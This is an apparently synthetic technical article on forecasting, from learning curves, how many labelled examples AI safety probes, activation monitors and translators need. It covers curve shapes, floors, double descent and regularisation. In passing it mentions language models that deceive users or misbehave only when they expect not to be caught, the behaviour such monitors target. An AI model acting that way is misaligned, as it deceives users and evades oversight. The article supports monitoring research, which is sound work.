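# Forecasting from learning curves how much data a safety probe, monitor or translator will need

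## What is a learning curve, and what does it mean to forecast a data requirement from it?

A learning curve shows how well a trained component performs on new cases as its training set grows. The data requirement is the smallest number of training examples at which the component reaches a stated target. To forecast it, developers train the component on the examples they have, see how quickly performance improves as the number of examples increases, and extend the curve to estimate how many they would need to reach the target.

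AI safety teams want such estimates for components that monitor or explain language models. When a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at every token (a word or piece of a word) in every layer. These activations contain much of the information the model has computed about the text, including information that never appears in its output. Extracting this information requires training a component on examples.

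### Probes, monitors and translators

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations to detect a property such as harmful intent. The simplest kind is a linear probe. To build one, an engineer records the activations at one layer and fits a weight for each. The probe's score is the weighted sum of the activations plus an offset. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on pairs of requests that differ in only a few words. In one pair, the harmful request asks which printer "turns out passable twenty pound notes at home", and the harmless one replaces "twenty pound" with "stage money". A good probe scores the harmful request higher. Their linear probe for a model with 7 billion parameters had 3,584 weights.

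A monitor is any system that watches another model's inputs, outputs or activations and flags some of them. It can be a probe or a second language model that reads the text. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on records of AI agents doing computer security work, some of it criminal. The probe, trained on more than a million labelled chunks of such records, caught 93.1% of the harmful chunks in the test, while a text monitor built on the language model Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. The comparison capped the false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases a monitor flags, at 5% on a separate set of records.

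A translator is a model trained to describe another model's activations in ordinary language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested one on models that play Taboo, giving hints about a secret word, such as "gold" or "moon", without ever saying it. They fed the player's activations to the translator and asked it for the secret word. It answered correctly 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. The translator had been trained on about a million examples, none of which came from a model that was keeping a secret.

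### Why labels are scarce, and why old ones run out

Each example used to train a probe or monitor needs a label, and few examples of the worst behaviours are available to label. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) describes the likely situation as thousands of records of good behaviour and one to three verified cases of misalignment. Cases are scarce either because training has made bad behaviour rare or because the model misbehaves only when it expects not to be caught.

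When records are plentiful, the main burden is labelling them. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) cites a team that had to label 500 steps of agent behaviour by hand as secure or insecure before it could build any detector, because no labelled collection existed. Deception is even harder to label, because the label is a claim about what a model believes and wants. Suppose developers train a model to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice. The answers mislead Alice, but the model may be producing them by reflex, without aiming to make her believe anything. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers still lack examples of strategic deception that they could label with confidence.

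Language models can do some of the labelling. Alfano and colleagues had a model judge each chunk by working through a fixed set of policy questions, and the chunk was left unlabelled if the possible routes through the questions led to different verdicts. Using a model makes a million labels feasible, but the probe also learns the model's mistakes.

For translators, the scarce resources are instead computing power and test cases with known answers. Some of their training data is easy to produce. Karvonen and colleagues trained theirs to predict the words just before or after a stretch of text from its activations alone, which works on any text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses no labels. One copy of a model turns an activation into a description, another copy rebuilds the activation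 from the description, and training rewards a close match. In an example from Anthropic's summary of that work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the description showed a model planning to end a rhyme on "rabbit" before it had written the line. But descriptions can also contain invented details, and for most activations nobody knows the right answer to check them against.

Wu and Wei assume that every new model and every new harm area needs a newly trained probe and new labels. The case for new labels is weaker when the labels describe requests. A request for help with counterfeiting is harmful whichever model receives it, so a team can run its old labelled requests through the new model and fit new probe weights. Labels about a model's own conduct do not carry over. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained their honesty probes on answers in which one particular model contradicted what it had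 shown it knew, and another model would have answered differently.

Sometimes a probe doesn't even need to be refitted. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. The probes separated harmful from harmless requests about as well as before. Each successor was derived from the base model its probe was trained on, so the result doesn't help a team that switches to an unrelated model.

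New harm areas are a stronger reason to collect new data. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that a single general deception probe gave less than a third of the improvement possible from matching a probe to each type of deception in hindsight.

### Examples on the axis, not training steps

Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, give the formal definition. Let S be a training set of n examples drawn at random, A(S) the component that a learning method A produces from it, and R(A(S)) that component's expected error on new cases. The learning curve is the average of R over all the training sets of size n that one might have drawn, as a function of n:

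E(n) = average over S of R(A(S)).

Nobody can compute this average exactly, so researchers estimate it. They set aside some examples as a test set and draw training sets of several sizes from the rest. Wu and Wei used ten sizes between 32 and a million, trained three times at each size, and scored every probe on the same 36,000 test examples.

In what follows, "learning curve" means a graph of performance against the number of training examples. Many engineers use the term for a graph of performance against the number of training steps. Mohr and van Rijn (2022), in *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning*, call the first an "observation" curve and the second an "iteration" curve, and warn that they look alike. A component that goes through the same 1,000 examples fifty times has taken many steps but has seen only 1,000 examples. The curve over steps shows how much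 the method can learn from a fixed set of examples, which helps in deciding when to stop training. Only the curve over examples helps in deciding whether to pay for more of them.

### AUROC, probe error and the floor

The vertical axis needs a measure of performance. For probes this is usually AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a probe gives three harmful requests the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four harmless ones 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. There are 3 × 4 = 12 ways to pair a harmful request with a harmless one. The harmful requests at 0.9 and 0.7 score higher than all four harmless ones, which gives eight correctly ordered pairs. The one at 0.4 scores higher than three of them, which gives three more. The AUROC is therefore 11/12, or about 0.92. A tie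 would count as half a correctly ordered pair.

A probe that scores at random has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. Probe error is 1 minus AUROC, so it is 0.5 for a random probe and 0 for a perfect one. Here it is about 0.08. Wu and Wei prefer the error because AUROC cannot exceed 1, which makes later gains look small. For example, raising AUROC from 0.96 to 0.98 halves the error, from 0.04 to 0.02.

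AUROC does not depend on an alarm threshold. With its threshold at 0.5, the same probe catches two of the three harmful requests and flags one of the four harmless ones. At 0.65, it still catches two and flags none. A monitor in use has to work at one threshold, so a forecast of its AUROC does not by itself predict how many false alarms it will raise.

Most learning curves level off at an error above zero, called the floor, which more examples of the same sort will not reduce. The floor can come from wrong labels, a probe too simple for the task, or a model whose activations do not represent the distinction clearly. Wu and Wei's probes for telling true statements from false ones still had an error of 0.18 on the smallest model of one family and 0.056 on the largest with a million labels.

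### From a partial curve to a number of examples

To forecast a data requirement, a team measures the error at a few training-set sizes, fits a function E(n) to those points, and solves E(n) = target for n. Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues (2022) describe this procedure for computer vision in *How Much More Data Do I Need?*. They took nested subsets of the available data (ten at most, to limit computation), trained and scored a model on each, fitted a curve by least squares, and found the smallest n at which the curve met the target. The team then collects that much data and trains again. If the model falls short, the team adds the new point to the fit and repeats the process. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) reports that medical statisticians do the same with pilot data, and that the accuracy of their forecasts varies.

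In an invented example, a team measures a probe error of 0.25 with 100 examples, 0.15 with 400 and 0.10 with 1,600. The function E(n) = 0.05 + 2/√n, one of many possible forms, passes through all three points and has a floor of 0.05. If the target error is 0.07, then 2/√n must equal 0.02, so √n is 100 and n is 10,000. The team has to label another 8,400 examples.

The same function can also predict the error for a given n. With 6,400 examples, it gives 0.05 + 2/80, or 0.075. To forecast the data requirement, the team instead fixes the error and solves for n. Where the curve is nearly flat, a small mistake in the predicted error becomes a large mistake in n. If the true floor were 0.06 instead of 0.05, the error at 6,400 examples would be 0.085 instead of 0.075, but the data requirement would be 40,000 instead of 10,000. A method that has predicted performance well can therefore still be poor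 at predicting data requirements.

### How a forecast differs from a sample-complexity bound

In learning theory, sample complexity is the number of examples needed to guarantee, with high probability, an error within a chosen margin of the best possible. The guarantee usually covers every distribution the data might come from, including the least favourable. The central quantity is the VC dimension, the largest number of points a family of classifiers can split into two groups in every possible way. For a linear probe, it is the number of weights plus one. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) restates the classical result that if some classifier in the family can get every case right, the best achievable worst-case error is of the order of the VC dimension divided by n, the number of training examples.

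A linear probe with 3,584 weights would then need roughly 3,585/0.05, or 72,000, examples to reach a worst-case error of 5%, up to a constant factor. With a few hundred examples, the formula guarantees nothing. Yet Tsatsos trained probes of that size and larger on fewer than 450 prompts, and their AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of a classifier that used only the words. The bound still holds, but Bousquet and colleagues point out that it traces only the upper edge of all possible learning curves, and that the worst distribution may differ at each n. A team has one source of data, and its curve can fall much faster than the bound.

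The bound's one advantage is that it needs no pilot data. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, combined the two approaches by taking the gap between two probing set-ups in a pilot study and solving a bound for the number of examples needed to confirm it. This is a sensible way to choose the sample size for a comparison, but it does not estimate how many examples a probe needs to reach a given error. A learning curve can be used to forecast that number, though with no guarantee that the forecast is right.

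### Ways for a forecast to fail

The fitted function may have the wrong shape. Several formulas can closely fit the same early points but diverge at larger amounts of data, and Viering and Loog conclude that no single formula suits all learning curves. On some curves, performance gets worse for a stretch as data is added. Mohr and van Rijn regarded such cases as exceptions in 2022, but according to the subtitle of *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a later database of learning curves, they are more common than researchers had thought.

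Noise in the measured points also makes the forecast less accurate. A different random draw of 100 training examples would have produced a somewhat different probe, and a small test set adds more noise. In the hand calculation above, lowering one harmless request's score from 0.6 to 0.35 would have raised the AUROC from 0.92 to 1. Repeated draws and a larger test set reduce the noise, but when positive examples are rare, a team has too few to do much of either.

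Sometimes the target error lies below the floor, and more of the same data cannot reach it. A formula without a floor will still predict a data requirement. In the invented example, a power law (a curve on which each doubling of the data multiplies the error by the same factor) drawn through the last two points predicts an error of 0.04 at about 37,000 examples, but the true curve never gets below 0.05. The team would pay for all those labels and miss its target. It needed cleaner labels, a different probe or a larger model to read from.

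Finally, a forecast can be accurate for the test set but not for deployment. Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, a collection of prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share the same alarming words, then tested them on harmless requests from another source that sound harmful. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of these. A learning curve measured on XSTest would not have shown this problem, however many points it had.

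## What shapes do learning curves take when more data keeps helping?

Four formulas describe most learning curves on which the error keeps falling. They differ mainly in how quickly the gains shrink as the training set grows.

### Four formulas

The power law is E(n) = a·n^(−b), where E is the error and n is the number of training examples. The constant a is the error the formula gives when n = 1, and b sets how steeply the curve falls. Taking logarithms gives log E = log a − b·log n, so the curve is a straight line with slope −b on log-log axes. Each doubling of the data multiplies the error by 2^(−b). Halving the error takes four times as much data if b = 0.5, and 1,024 times as much if b = 0.1.

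Adding a floor c to the power law gives E(n) = c + a·n^(−b). On log-log axes, this curve starts out almost straight and then levels off at c. Mohr and van Rijn describe this formula as by far the most prominent model of learning curves. Its weakness is that c is hard to estimate from a curve that has not begun to level off.

The exponential is E(n) = c + a·e^(−n/s). Every s additional examples shrink the gap above the floor c to 37% of what it was. An exponential therefore approaches its floor much faster than a power law, on which the data has to double each time to shrink the gap by a fixed factor. Plotting log(E − c) against n gives a straight line. On log-log axes, an exponential without a floor bends downwards more and more steeply.

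The Hill curve, which statisticians call log-logistic, is E(n) = c + (e₀ − c)/(1 + (n/h)^g). Here e₀ is the error with no examples, which is 0.5 for a probe that guesses. The half-gain size h is the number of examples at which the error has fallen halfway from e₀ to the plateau c, and g sets the steepness. When n is much smaller than h, the error stays near e₀. When n is much larger than h, the formula is close to c + (e₀ − c)·(h/n)^g, a power law with a floor. On log-log axes the curve is flat, then sloping, then flat again.

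With g = 1, the Hill curve is a hyperbola, which psychologists have fitted to human learning. According to *Seer* (2026), Thurstone compared 40 curve shapes in 1919 on data from people learning to type and found that the hyperbola fitted best. In 1978, Mazur and Hastie preferred it to the exponential after a word-recall experiment. Wu and Wei use the same form for safety probes.

The table applies all four formulas to the invented probe from the previous section, which had an error of 0.25 with 100 examples and 0.15 with 400.

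| Examples | Power law: 1.364·n^(−0.3685) | Power law with floor: 0.05 + 2·n^(−0.5) | Exponential: 0.137 + 0.232·e^(−n/139) | Hill curve: 0.096 + 0.404/(1 + n/62) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.251 |
| 200 | 0.194 | 0.191 | 0.192 | 0.192 |
| 400 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| 1,600 | 0.090 | 0.100 | 0.137 | 0.111 |
| 6,400 | 0.054 | 0.075 | 0.137 | 0.100 |
| 25,600 | 0.032 | 0.063 | 0.137 | 0.097 |
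| 102,400 | 0.019 | 0.056 | 0.137 | 0.096 |

Up to 400 examples, the formulas' predicted errors differ by at most 0.003. A different random draw of training examples could easily change the measured error by more than that. At 102,400 examples, the highest prediction is seven times the lowest. To reach an error of 0.07, the probe needs about 3,200 examples under the power law and 10,000 under the power law with a floor. Under the other two formulas, it never reaches that error.

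### How the frequency of situations produces these shapes

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, derived both an exponential and a power law from a learner that only memorises. It answers correctly in any situation that occurred in its training set and fails in every other. Suppose situation i occurs with probability p_i. A training set of n independent examples misses it with probability (1 − p_i)^n, and the next test case is that situation with probability p_i. Summing over all situations gives the expected error:

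E(n) = Σ p_i·(1 − p_i)^n.

If K situations are equally common, every p_i is 1/K and the sum is (1 − 1/K)^n, which is close to e^(−n/K). The share of cases not yet seen falls exponentially. With K = 100, it is 37% after 100 examples and 0.004% after 1,000.

In many real collections, a few situations are common and a long tail of others is rare. Word frequencies in text are the standard example. They roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the i-th most common item has a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)) for some α above zero. After n examples, the learner has probably met every situation more common than about one in n, which covers ranks up to about n^(1/(1+α)). The share of cases beyond rank i falls as i^(−α), so the share of cases the learner has not met falls as a power law, n^(−α/(1+α)).

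Novikov (2026) proves both results together in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems* and gives the constant. For α = 1, the unseen share is about 0.69/√n, or 6.9% after 100 examples and 2.2% after 1,000. After 100 examples, this share is far smaller than it is for a learner facing 100 equally common situations, but after 1,000 it is far larger because rare situations keep turning up.

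When situations come in groups of different frequency, the error is a sum of exponentials, and the curve can flatten for a while before falling further. Suppose ten kinds of request make up half of all cases and a thousand rare kinds make up the other half. The memorising learner has an error of 0.48 after 100 examples and 0.45 after 200. By then it has met almost all the common kinds and is only starting on the rare ones, so a team might mistake its slow progress for a floor. After 5,000 examples the error is 0.04.

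Novikov concludes that the shape of a learning curve mostly reflects the environment and only secondarily the learner. The formula for the unseen share supports this, but it describes a learner that never generalises, which Novikov lists as a limitation. A probe does generalise, so weights fitted to requests about counterfeiting may also work on requests about forged passports. The situations that count are therefore the ones the probe has to learn separately. Nobody knows their number or frequencies in advance, and the shape of a measured curve doesn't reveal them, because the same curve can have different causes. Novikov shows that averaging many exponentials with suitably varied speeds also produces a power law.

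### What learning theory proves about the rates

The worst-case bounds of the previous section allow the data source to change with n. Bousquet and colleagues instead fixed the source and let n grow. Assuming that the family of classifiers contains some with error as close to zero as one likes, they proved that every nontrivial family has one of three best achievable rates: exponential, 1/n, or arbitrarily slow.

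A finite family of classifiers has an exponential rate. Let ε be the smallest nonzero error among them. A classifier with nonzero error classifies all n random examples correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)^n. If the family has M members, the probability that at least one classifier with nonzero error gets all n right is at most M·(1 − ε)^n.

Error falls at a rate of 1/n for rules of the form "flag every score above t". Among n random scores, the highest harmless one and the lowest harmful one typically lie about 1/n apart, and the true threshold could be anywhere between them. A linear probe applies such a threshold to a weighted sum, so on some data sources its error falls no faster than 1/n. The bound based on its VC dimension shows that it can achieve this rate.

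If the family contains every possible rule, then for any learning method and any rate, however slow, some data source produces a curve that is at least that slow at infinitely many dataset sizes.

Labels in practice contain mistakes, so the relevant measure is the gap between a classifier's error and the lowest error in its family. Hanneke and Moran (2026) proved in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* that this gap can shrink at four rates. For finite families it shrinks exponentially. For infinite families it shrinks almost exponentially, faster than 1/√n, or arbitrarily slowly. Hanneke and Xu (2025), in *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning*, studied the simple method of picking whichever classifier makes the fewest training mistakes. They found that the gap then shrinks exponentially, faster than 1/√n, or arbitrarily slowly. Linear probes have the middle rate, faster than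 1/√n.

The same method can have differently shaped learning curves on different data. Viering and Loog cite two results for the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new case the label of the most similar training example. If the two classes are equally common and lie far apart, the classifier is wrong only when all n training examples come from the other class, so its error is 2^(−n). In one case where the classes overlap, its error falls towards 1/3, and the remaining gap shrinks roughly as 1.5/n².

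These theorems narrow down the long-run shape of the curve, but they aren't enough to forecast how much data a team will need. Each rate comes with constants that depend on the data source, and the team doesn't know them. Gaps of 10/n and 10,000/n shrink at the same rate, but shrinking the second to a given size takes a thousand times as much data.

Measured exponents are also often smaller than the theory suggests. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained neural networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. The exponent b was mostly between 0.07 and 0.35. Halving the error takes about seven times the data when b is 0.35, and about 20,000 times when b is 0.07. Hutter points out that a model with a fixed number of parameters should eventually improve as 1/√n or 1/n, and conjectures that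 smaller exponents come from data of unlimited complexity, such as a tail of rare situations that never runs out. For a probe, a simpler possibility is that the measured dataset sizes are still too small to show the long-run rate.

### The slow start before a power law

A power law cannot describe a learning curve from the beginning. At ten examples, the two power laws in the table give errors of 0.58 and 0.68, which are worse than guessing. Real curves start near the error that guessing would give and stay there for a while before falling. *Learning Curves for Drug Response Prediction in Cancer Cell Lines* describes the full curve on log-log axes as a flat stretch, then a straight slope, then a plateau.

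That 2020 paper attributes the flat stretch to having too few examples to learn anything that carries over to new cases. Hestness and colleagues saw the same flat stretch when they trained classifiers to tell 1,000 kinds of object apart, using between 1 and 800 images of each kind. Below about 25 images per kind, the classifiers did little better than guessing, with errors near 99.9%. Above that, the error followed a power law.

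*Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart, 2025) works out how long the slow start lasts for one kind of artificial data. Each label generates strings of symbols through several layers of rules, and networks are trained to recover the label from the string. A network can learn a rule only once the correlation between a group of symbols and the label stands out from chance. With v symbols per layer, m equally likely rules per symbol and L layers, this takes about v·m^L examples. For 25 symbols per layer, 25 rules per symbol and two layers, that is about 15,600. The learning curve is S-shaped and falls most steeply around that number of examples.

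When the frequencies of the rules in one layer followed Zipf's law, the error eventually fell as n^(−α/(1+α)), the same power law that Hutter derived for a memorising learner. The frequencies determined the exponent, but the power law appeared only well beyond v·m^(L−1) examples (625 in this case), a threshold that rises with the depth L of the structure. When the networks had to predict the next symbol instead of the label, the long-run exponent depended on the layers of rules and not on their frequencies.

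A power law fitted only to the slow start of a learning curve extends that shallow slope to the whole curve, so it overestimates how much data is needed. Suppose a probe's true error after n examples is 0.5/(1 + n/1,000), a Hill curve without a floor. The error reaches 0.05 at 9,000 examples. A power law through the errors at 250 and 500 examples predicts that this will take about 680,000 examples. One through the errors at 2,000 and 4,000 examples predicts about 10,200, which is nearly right.

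Jain, Swaminathan and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-Learning Approach to Predicting Performance and Data Requirements*, found this problem in image recognition with about five examples per class. On log-log axes, the error curve bent at first and straightened only later. In the example they plot, an ordinary power law overestimated the data requirement twelvefold. They instead fit a curve that bends until a switching point and is straight after it. A separate model, trained on learning curves from other datasets, predicts the switching point. In the same example, this method reduced the estimate to 1.9 times the true requirement.

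### Why AUROC can look saturated while the error keeps falling

Suppose a probe's error is 3.2/√n, where n is the number of training examples and error is 1 − AUROC, the share of positive-negative pairs that the probe ranks in the wrong order. At 400, 1,600, 6,400, 25,600 and 102,400 examples, its AUROC is 0.84, 0.92, 0.96, 0.98 and 0.99. Each fourfold increase in data halves the error, so the error falls in a straight line on log-log axes. On linear axes, AUROC flattens as it approaches its maximum of 1, which makes it look as though more data will soon stop helping.

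Now suppose that another probe has an error of 0.02 + 2.8/√n, so its error has a floor of 0.02. Its AUROC at the same sizes is 0.84, 0.91, 0.945, 0.963 and 0.971, and the graph looks much like the one for the probe without a floor. Each fourfold increase in data multiplies the error of the probe without a floor by 0.5, but for this probe the factors are 0.56, 0.61, 0.68 and 0.77. This difference is visible early in a plot of the log error, when it is still hard to see in the AUROC.

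Wu and Wei found the same contrast when they varied the size of the monitored model. Across seven models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, AUROC curved towards 1 while the log error fell in a nearly straight line.

When a curve is fitted on a log scale, noise in the smallest errors can distort the whole fit, because a difference between 0.01 and 0.02 counts as much as one between 0.2 and 0.4. Viering and Loog note that a least-squares fit to the logarithms does not minimise the squared error on the original scale, and that doing so requires a non-linear fit.

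Exponents also depend on the measure. For the same image classifiers, Hestness and colleagues found an exponent of 0.309 when only the first guess counted and 0.488 when any of the top five guesses could be right. A team should therefore fit the curve using the same measure as its target.

### Which formulas fit best

Many of the comparisons that Viering and Loog review favour the power law. Frey and Fisher found that it fitted the learning curves of decision trees best on 12 of 14 datasets, even without a floor. Gu and colleagues used larger datasets, added logistic regression, and found that the power law with a floor extrapolated best overall. Kolachina and colleagues also preferred it after comparing several formulas in 30 machine translation settings.

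In another study, of decision trees on 121 datasets, the exponential fitted best most often. On 86 of the datasets, at least one formula fitted well. The exponential had the lowest error on 64 of these and the power law with a floor on 13. That study scored each formula only on the points used to fit it, so it does not show which one predicts best.

The disagreement may come partly from the type of input. In experiments with neural networks on artificial problems, the curves were exponential when the inputs were binary and followed a power law when the inputs were real numbers. This agrees with the theory, since a fixed number of binary inputs allows only finitely many different classifiers. Activations are real numbers, which is a modest reason to expect power laws for probes.

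The largest comparison in the review found that formulas with four constants did best. With enough measured points, the Morgan-Mercer-Flodin formula (the Hill curve in different notation) and the Weibull formula (an exponential in which a power of n replaces n) beat the four-constant versions of the exponential and the power law. *LCDB 1.1* describes this advantage as one of interpolation, meaning predictions between the measured sizes. A formula with four constants also needs more points to estimate them, and a partial curve may have only a few.

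For deep learning, Viering and Loog consider the power law only a good candidate, because studies that report it have seldom tested alternatives. They found no formula that suits all learning curves, so they recommend fitting several and reporting how well the best one fits. They also advise holding some measured points out of the fit to test the predictions, because the formula with the closest fit may not predict best.

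## When does more data fail to help, or make a component worse?

In some real learning curves, error rises as the training set grows, which none of the formulas in the previous section can describe. The rise remains after averaging over many random training sets, so an unlucky draw of examples does not explain it.

A learning curve is monotone if adding an example never raises the expected error E(n), so that E(n + 1) ≤ E(n) for every n. *Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity* (2019) defines the property for one data source and one measure of error at a time, because the same method can be monotone on one source and not on another.

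A curve is convex if its gains shrink as data is added. On linear axes, each point lies on or below the straight line between any two points on either side of it. Errors of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.25 at 100, 200 and 300 examples make a curve that is both monotone and convex. If the middle error were 0.38, the curve would still be monotone but not convex, because 0.38 is above the line between the outer points, which passes through 0.325 at 200 examples. A curve is ill-behaved if it is not monotone or not convex.

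### A peak where examples roughly equal parameters

Least squares chooses the weights that minimise the squared difference between a probe's scores and the labels. Suppose each example has d features, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, and its label is a weighted sum of them plus random noise with variance σ². When n is above d + 1, the expected squared error, beyond the noise that no probe can predict, is

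σ²·d/(n − d − 1).

The derivation uses a table X of features, with one row per example, and a column η of label noise. The fitted weights differ from the true ones by (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀη. Averaged over the noise, the squared length of this error is σ² times the sum of the d diagonal entries of (XᵀX)⁻¹. For normal features, each entry averages 1/(n − d − 1).

A linear probe on Qwen2.5-7B has d = 3,584. Its error is 239σ² with 3,600 examples, 8.6σ² with 4,000, and 0.56σ² with 10,000. Going from 3,600 to 4,000 examples cuts the error by a factor of 28.

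With fewer examples than weights, many sets of weights fit the training labels exactly. Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, analyses the shortest of them, which is the one gradient descent finds when it starts from zero. If B is the squared length of the true weights, the error for large d is about

(1 − n/d)·B + σ²·n/(d − n).

The first part falls because each example reveals one more direction of the true weights. The second part rises because the probe also fits the noise in each new label. When n is close to d, a new example lies almost entirely in directions that earlier examples have covered, so the probe has to put a huge weight on the small component that is new to fit the noise. Once n is well above d, no set of weights can fit every label exactly, and the noise averages out.

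With B = 1 and σ² = 0.25, the error falls to 0.75 at 1,792 examples, then rises, and does not return to 0.75 until about 4,780. No single number of examples marks where the probe meets a target error of 0.80, because it does so between about 1,130 and 2,280 examples and again from about 4,700.

A peak in AUROC is less dramatic than this, because a probe whose weights are mostly noise ranks cases almost at random, and its probe error approaches 0.5 instead of growing without limit. Activations are also neither independent nor normal, so the calculation only roughly locates the range of n where error peaks. Viering and Loog trace the first observation of such a peak to 1989, in a least-squares classifier, and cite later work that found several peaks below n = d.

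### What regularisation does to the peak

L2 regularisation adds a penalty to the training loss, equal to a constant λ times the sum of the squared weights. Fitting noise with huge weights therefore incurs a large penalty. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) proves that in the setting above, the best λ is dσ²/B whatever the number of examples, and that with this λ the expected error never rises as examples are added. Any larger fixed λ also prevents a rise. In the example, the best λ is 896.

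| Examples | Error without regularisation | Error with the best λ |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 1,792 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 3,000 | 1.45 | 0.46 |
| 3,600 | 59.7 | 0.39 |
| 4,000 | 2.16 | 0.35 |
| 10,000 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

The penalty matters most near the peak and makes little difference far from it. The proof does not cover a λ below the best one, and a very small λ leaves the curve close to the unregularised one. The result also does not hold for all data. Nakkiran and colleagues constructed a data distribution, with non-normal features and noise that varies between inputs, for which the error can rise with more data even at the best λ.

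The simpler of Wu and Wei's two probes is a logistic regression with an L2 penalty. On Qwen2.5-7B it has 3,584 weights, and one of their ten training-set sizes was close to that, at 3,162 examples. At that size, the noise part of the error for unregularised least squares would be 7.5σ². Yet Wu and Wei describe their probe's error as falling towards its floor, and a formula without a peak fits their measurements to within 0.025 on average. The penalty is a plausible reason for the lack of a peak, but they did not train an unregularised probe for comparison, and logistic regression minimises a different loss from least squares.

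### Dips when training does not optimise the score

On a dipping curve, performance improves at first, then gets worse and never recovers. According to Viering and Loog, this can happen only when no component of the chosen type can get every case right and training minimises something other than the score on the vertical axis. The second condition usually holds for AUROC, which is hard to optimise directly, so engineers train on a substitute loss.

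A made-up probe with one feature shows how this works. Every harmless request has the value 0. Of the harmful requests, 95% have the value 1, and the other 5%, written in an unusual code, have the value −50. The best linear probe gives the feature a positive weight and has an AUROC of 0.95. But least squares gives it a positive weight only if the harmful training examples average above 0. The average over all harmful requests is 0.95 − 2.5 = −1.55, so with enough data the weight turns negative and the AUROC falls to 0.05.

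A small training set often gives a better probe because it happens to contain no coded requests. With five harmful and five harmless examples, the set contains none 77% of the time, and the expected AUROC is 0.75. The expected AUROC falls to 0.59 with ten of each and 0.12 with fifty of each. Logistic regression would fail in the same way, and L2 regularisation would not help because it shrinks the weight without changing its sign. A probe that could flag both very low and high values would solve the problem.

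Performance can also dip when the training examples come from a different source than the test cases. Training then minimises error on the training source rather than on the test cases, and adding examples makes the component fit that source more closely.

### Sudden drops after a long plateau

Some curves are monotone but not convex: they stay near chance for a long time and then improve abruptly. Viering and Loog built a small example with 100 features and labels of +1 or −1. The first 99 features are random noise, and the last is the label divided by 100. A weight of 100 on the last feature and zero on the others classifies every data point correctly.

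With fewer than 100 examples, the noise features can also fit the training labels. Their values are about a hundred times as large as the other features', so they usually need much smaller weights to do this, and the minimum-norm solution relies mostly on them. At 100 examples, only the true rule fits exactly, and the error drops sharply. If the labels were noisy, the least-squares error would peak at this point instead.

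Most of the theory concerns simple networks whose weights can take only two values. Viering and Loog note that the jumps it predicts should be more gradual in practice. The drops in *LCDB 1.1* came from a small neural network, the multilayer perceptron. *LCDB 1.1* selected these examples by eye, and putting the features on a common scale removed the drop in every one. This fits the 100-feature case, where the informative feature is hard to use only because its values are so small.

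### An instruction probe that got worse with more synthetic data

In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes on Gemma-3-27B activations to detect whether an assistant's reply does what the user asked. Language models wrote the training conversations from a general prompt that defined the concept and gave one example but contained no information about the test conversations.

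With conversations written by Llama-3.3-70B, the mean AUROC rose from 0.568 at 10 examples to 0.719 at 30 and 0.778 at 80. It then fell to 0.766 at 110, 0.745 at 170, 0.741 at 350 and 0.712 at 590. Between 80 and 590 examples, the probe error (1 − AUROC) grew by 30%, from 0.222 to 0.288.

The fall is too large to be noise from the choice of examples. Checkervarty averaged eight random draws at each size and puts the standard error of a change between neighbouring sizes at 0.01 or less. But the draws all came from one set of 600 conversations, so the draws of 590 examples were nearly identical. A new set of conversations from the same model and prompt might have given a different curve.

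A peak of the least-squares kind is unlikely to have caused the fall, which began at 80 examples, far fewer than the probe's thousands of weights. Training also penalized large weights and used early stopping, which ends training when performance on separate examples stops improving. The probe got worse even though those separate examples came from the same sources as the test conversations.

A more likely cause is overfitting to the style of the synthetic data. Suppose Llama tends to write disobedient replies in a slightly different tone from obedient ones. A probe trained on a few dozen conversations learns the broad difference between the two classes. With hundreds, it can also learn the tone, which separates the synthetic classes well but is useless on replies from elsewhere. The probe's score on held-out synthetic conversations would then keep rising while its score on the test conversations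 fell.

Two comparisons support this explanation and suggest that the fault lies in what Llama wrote from the general prompt. When the prompt described the kinds of conversation in the test, probes trained on Llama's data improved from 0.803 with 80 examples to 0.879 with 590. With the general prompt, probes trained on data from three other models also did better with 590 examples than with 80. The one trained on DeepSeek-V4-Pro's data improved from 0.592 to 0.789.

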